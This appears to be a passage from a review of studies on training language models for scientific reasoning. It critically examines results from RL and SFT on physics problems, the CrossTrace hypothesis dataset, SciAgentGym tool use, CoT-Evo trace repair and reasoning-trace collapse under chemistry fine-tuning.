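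On the problems chosen for RL, wrong attempts fell from 1,378 to 480 out of 2,000. Serious factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt, while other types of error stayed about as frequent. SFT reduced wrong attempts by a similar proportion, but it reduced serious factual errors only from 0.51 to 0.44 per wrong attempt. On the ten problems in both selections, the two methods reduced factual errors by similar amounts, and most of the remaining errors were mathematical.

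Woodward and colleagues conclude that RL mainly grounded the student in correct knowledge of the subject. The only physics text RL gave the student was the problem statements, so RL probably made the student recall what it already knew more reliably. The evidence for even this is indirect. The "factual" error type also includes misreading the problem and contradicting an earlier step, and the remaining wrong attempts come mostly from problems that stayed hard, which may depend less on facts. When the team repeated the sorting on 52 attempts with another language model, factual errors made up 10% of all errors instead of 17%.

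Before training, the student explicitly corrected itself about 24 times per attempt. RL left this unchanged, while SFT cut it to 14. SFT also lengthened wrong attempts by a third, to about 12,500 tokens. The team suggests that SFT overrides a model's own reasoning habits more than RL does.

The student's scores did not track how advanced a topic was, either before or after training. Before training, the student scored 49% on Easy problems about postgraduate topics and 33% on those about undergraduate topics. The team takes this as a sign that long calculations are a bigger obstacle than missing knowledge. The reference solutions for the postgraduate problems were 22% shorter than those for the undergraduate problems, although the team describes solution length as flat across topics. Gemini seems to have made advanced problems easy by requiring less calculation. That fits the team's explanation,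 but it also makes the dataset a poor test of advanced knowledge.

### CrossTrace and the writing of hypotheses

*CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) tested transfer between biomedicine and computing on a very different task. The model receives a summary of existing knowledge in a field and has to propose a new hypothesis, the reasoning behind it and a way to test it. There is no single right answer, so the scores are based on similarity to the hypothesis in a published paper or on another language model's rating.

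The dataset has 1,389 traces, which Claude Sonnet 4 extracted from recent preprints. Of these, 518 are biomedical, 605 are about artificial intelligence, and 266 apply computing to biology or medicine. Each trace has three to six short steps, each supported by a quotation from the paper. A record averages about 600 tokens, compared with 4,700 for an example in s1K. The traces follow the argument that scientists wrote up afterwards, without the false starts of a long reasoning trace.

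Bouras fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,180 of these records. This raised GPT-4o's average rating of the model's hypotheses from 0.828 to 0.912, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 50 computing papers from an older dataset, HypoGen. Adding 2,360 HypoGen records to the training data and using each CrossTrace record twice raised the rating to 0.968. That second rise is not evidence of transfer, because the added records came from the same source as the test papers and the training set was four times as large.

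Much of the gain over the original model may come from format. The share of responses with all the required parts rose from 0% to 100%, because the original model wrote a single paragraph instead of the separate fields the task called for. One measure compares the response's "spark", a core idea of four to six words, with the one taken from the paper. The score on this measure rose from 0.221 to 0.620, but a model that never writes a separate spark is unlikely to score well. GPT-4o's rating is probably less affected by format, though a judge may still prefer a well-organised response.

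Comparing fine-tuned students with each other largely avoids the problem. Bouras trained three students on 1,180 records each. The table shows how similar in meaning their hypotheses and sparks were to the published ones, with a maximum score of 1.

| Training data | CrossTrace test, hypothesis | CrossTrace test, spark | HypoGen test, hypothesis | HypoGen test, spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypoGen only | 0.567 | 0.488 | 0.769 | 0.609 |
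| CrossTrace only | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.558 |
| Half of each | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.767 | 0.549 |

For hypotheses, the student trained on half of each dataset came within 1% of the specialist on each test. Bouras concludes that the traces teach a form of scientific reasoning that fields share. For sparks, however, the mixed student was 7% behind one specialist and 10% behind the other.

A simpler explanation for the near-parity is that 590 records from a field may teach almost as much as 1,180, so removing half would make little difference, whatever replaced them. A student trained on 590 records alone would settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

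The mixture also contains less biomedicine than Bouras suggests by calling it equal parts biomedical and computing data. Because 44% of CrossTrace is about artificial intelligence, only about a fifth of the mixture is purely biomedical. Training on biomedicine alone and testing on computing would test transfer much more clearly.

Three experts rated 15 hypotheses by the mixed student at 3.84 out of 5 overall, without knowing how the model had been trained. They did not rate hypotheses by the original model, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of training.

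### Learning to use scientific tools

In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the sciences more cleanly. Their test has 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. The model can use 1,780 software tools, such as one that looks up a molecule's properties and one that calculates which colours a thin film reflects. A task counts as solved only if every part of the answer is correct.

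To make training examples, a program linked tools so that each one's output fit the next one's input, then ran the chain. A language model then wrote a question that the chain would answer. Some examples included a failed tool call and its correction. The full training set has 11,074 examples, so it is not small by the standards of s1 or LIMO.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which accepts text and images, on several versions of the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks each student solved with tools.

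| Training data | Physics (109 tasks) | Chemistry (81) | Life sciences (32) | Materials (37) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 23.4 |
| Physics tools | 30.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 28.2 |
| Chemistry tools | 24.8 | 35.6 | 31.2 | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| All scientific tools | 33.0 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 9.1 | 30.1 |
| Generic tools | 21.1 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 18.5 |

Training on physics or chemistry alone raised the score in every other science, as transfer would, but only by a few tasks each. Physics training added about two tasks in chemistry, four in materials science and less than one in the life sciences. Together, these three subjects gained about 4 points, or 0.9 standard errors. Chemistry training also added about 4 points outside chemistry, or one standard error. The materials science scores look especially unreliable, because both single-subject students did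 much better there than the student trained on everything.

Training on generic tools, such as web search and calendars, lowered the overall score by 4.9 points, though that loss could be due to chance. The evidence that the kind of tool matters is much stronger, because the gap between the generic student and either single-science student is 9.7 points, or about 2.6 standard errors.

On one engineering problem, the model had to find the greatest load a truss can carry and then say whether reversing the force changes it. Both students used the software to calculate the two loads. The student trained on all the scientific tools reported both, but the student trained on generic tools reported only one, so the benefit here was in finishing the task.

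Results without tools are a better measure of whether the model itself had improved at science. The student trained on tools from all four sciences clearly improved only in chemistry, where its score rose from 13.8% to 30.4%. It did not improve in the life sciences, gained about one task in materials science and lost one or two in physics.

### Teachers that reason wrongly

Specialist training data needs a teacher that understands the specialty. *CoT-Evo* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found such a teacher hard to obtain. The study collected traces for biology questions about laboratory procedures and chemistry questions about editing molecules and predicting reactions. With a single teacher, only 38% of the biology traces and 35% of the chemistry traces were correct and usable. Taking the best correct trace from six sources,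 including DeepSeek-R1, raised these figures to 54% and 52%.

The researchers' own method selects and repairs traces over up to five rounds. Several models write traces for the same question, some with notes on the relevant science. Traces score higher if they reach the right answer, have a suitable length and use the notes correctly. The program then repairs weak traces by adding steps from better ones, cutting repetition, or showing a model the right answer so that it can find its mistake. By the end, 73% of the biology traces and 70% of the chemistry traces were usable.

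Student models trained on these traces usually did better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put the steps of a laboratory procedure in exactly the right order 23% of the time before training, 35% after training on one teacher's correct traces, and 45% after training on the improved traces. Its accuracy in editing molecules was 18% before training, 45% with the correct traces, and 60% with the improved ones.

Better traces are only one possible reason. The method also recovered questions that the single teacher had failed, so the student got about twice as many examples, including harder ones. Feng and colleagues credit both the quality and the quantity of the data, but their evidence for quality is GPT-5's ratings of the traces. Training a separate student on each kind of trace, using the same questions, would separate the two effects.

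The study also did not train a student on the wrong traces. Wrong answers did little visible harm in s1 and OpenThoughts, but a trace that misstates how a molecule reacts could teach the student something false. The tests cover the same kinds of questions as the training data, so they don't measure transfer between chemistry and biology either.

### Chemistry training that removes the traces

Many specialist datasets contain no reasoning traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) examined how fine-tuning on such data affects reasoning models. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers came with an explanation but no separate trace. Every hundred updates, they tested the models on chemistry, school mathematics and programming.

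The models often no longer reasoned before answering. Twist and colleagues call this reasoning-trace collapse, and they count a trace as valid only if it is complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. In several cases, the share of responses with a valid trace fell sharply, but accuracy on those responses stayed high. These models had kept much of their ability to reason but used it less often.

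A model can stop writing reasoning traces for most questions without its ordinary test score falling much. Suppose it is right 80% of the time with a trace and 70% without one. If the share of responses with traces falls from 100% to 20%, overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 72%. The loss would be much larger on harder problems, where traces make more difference. The accuracy of the remaining traces can also mislead, since the model may keep reasoning mainly on questions that suit it.

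Anyone who fine-tunes a reasoning model on short scientific explanations like those in MegaScience risks this failure. Twist and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy called loss masking, which leaves chosen parts of a training example out of the loss. If the part where the trace should be is left out, training no longer directly rewards the model for leaving it empty. Masking preserved much of the reasoning, kept task performance strong, and did not require a teacher to write new traces.
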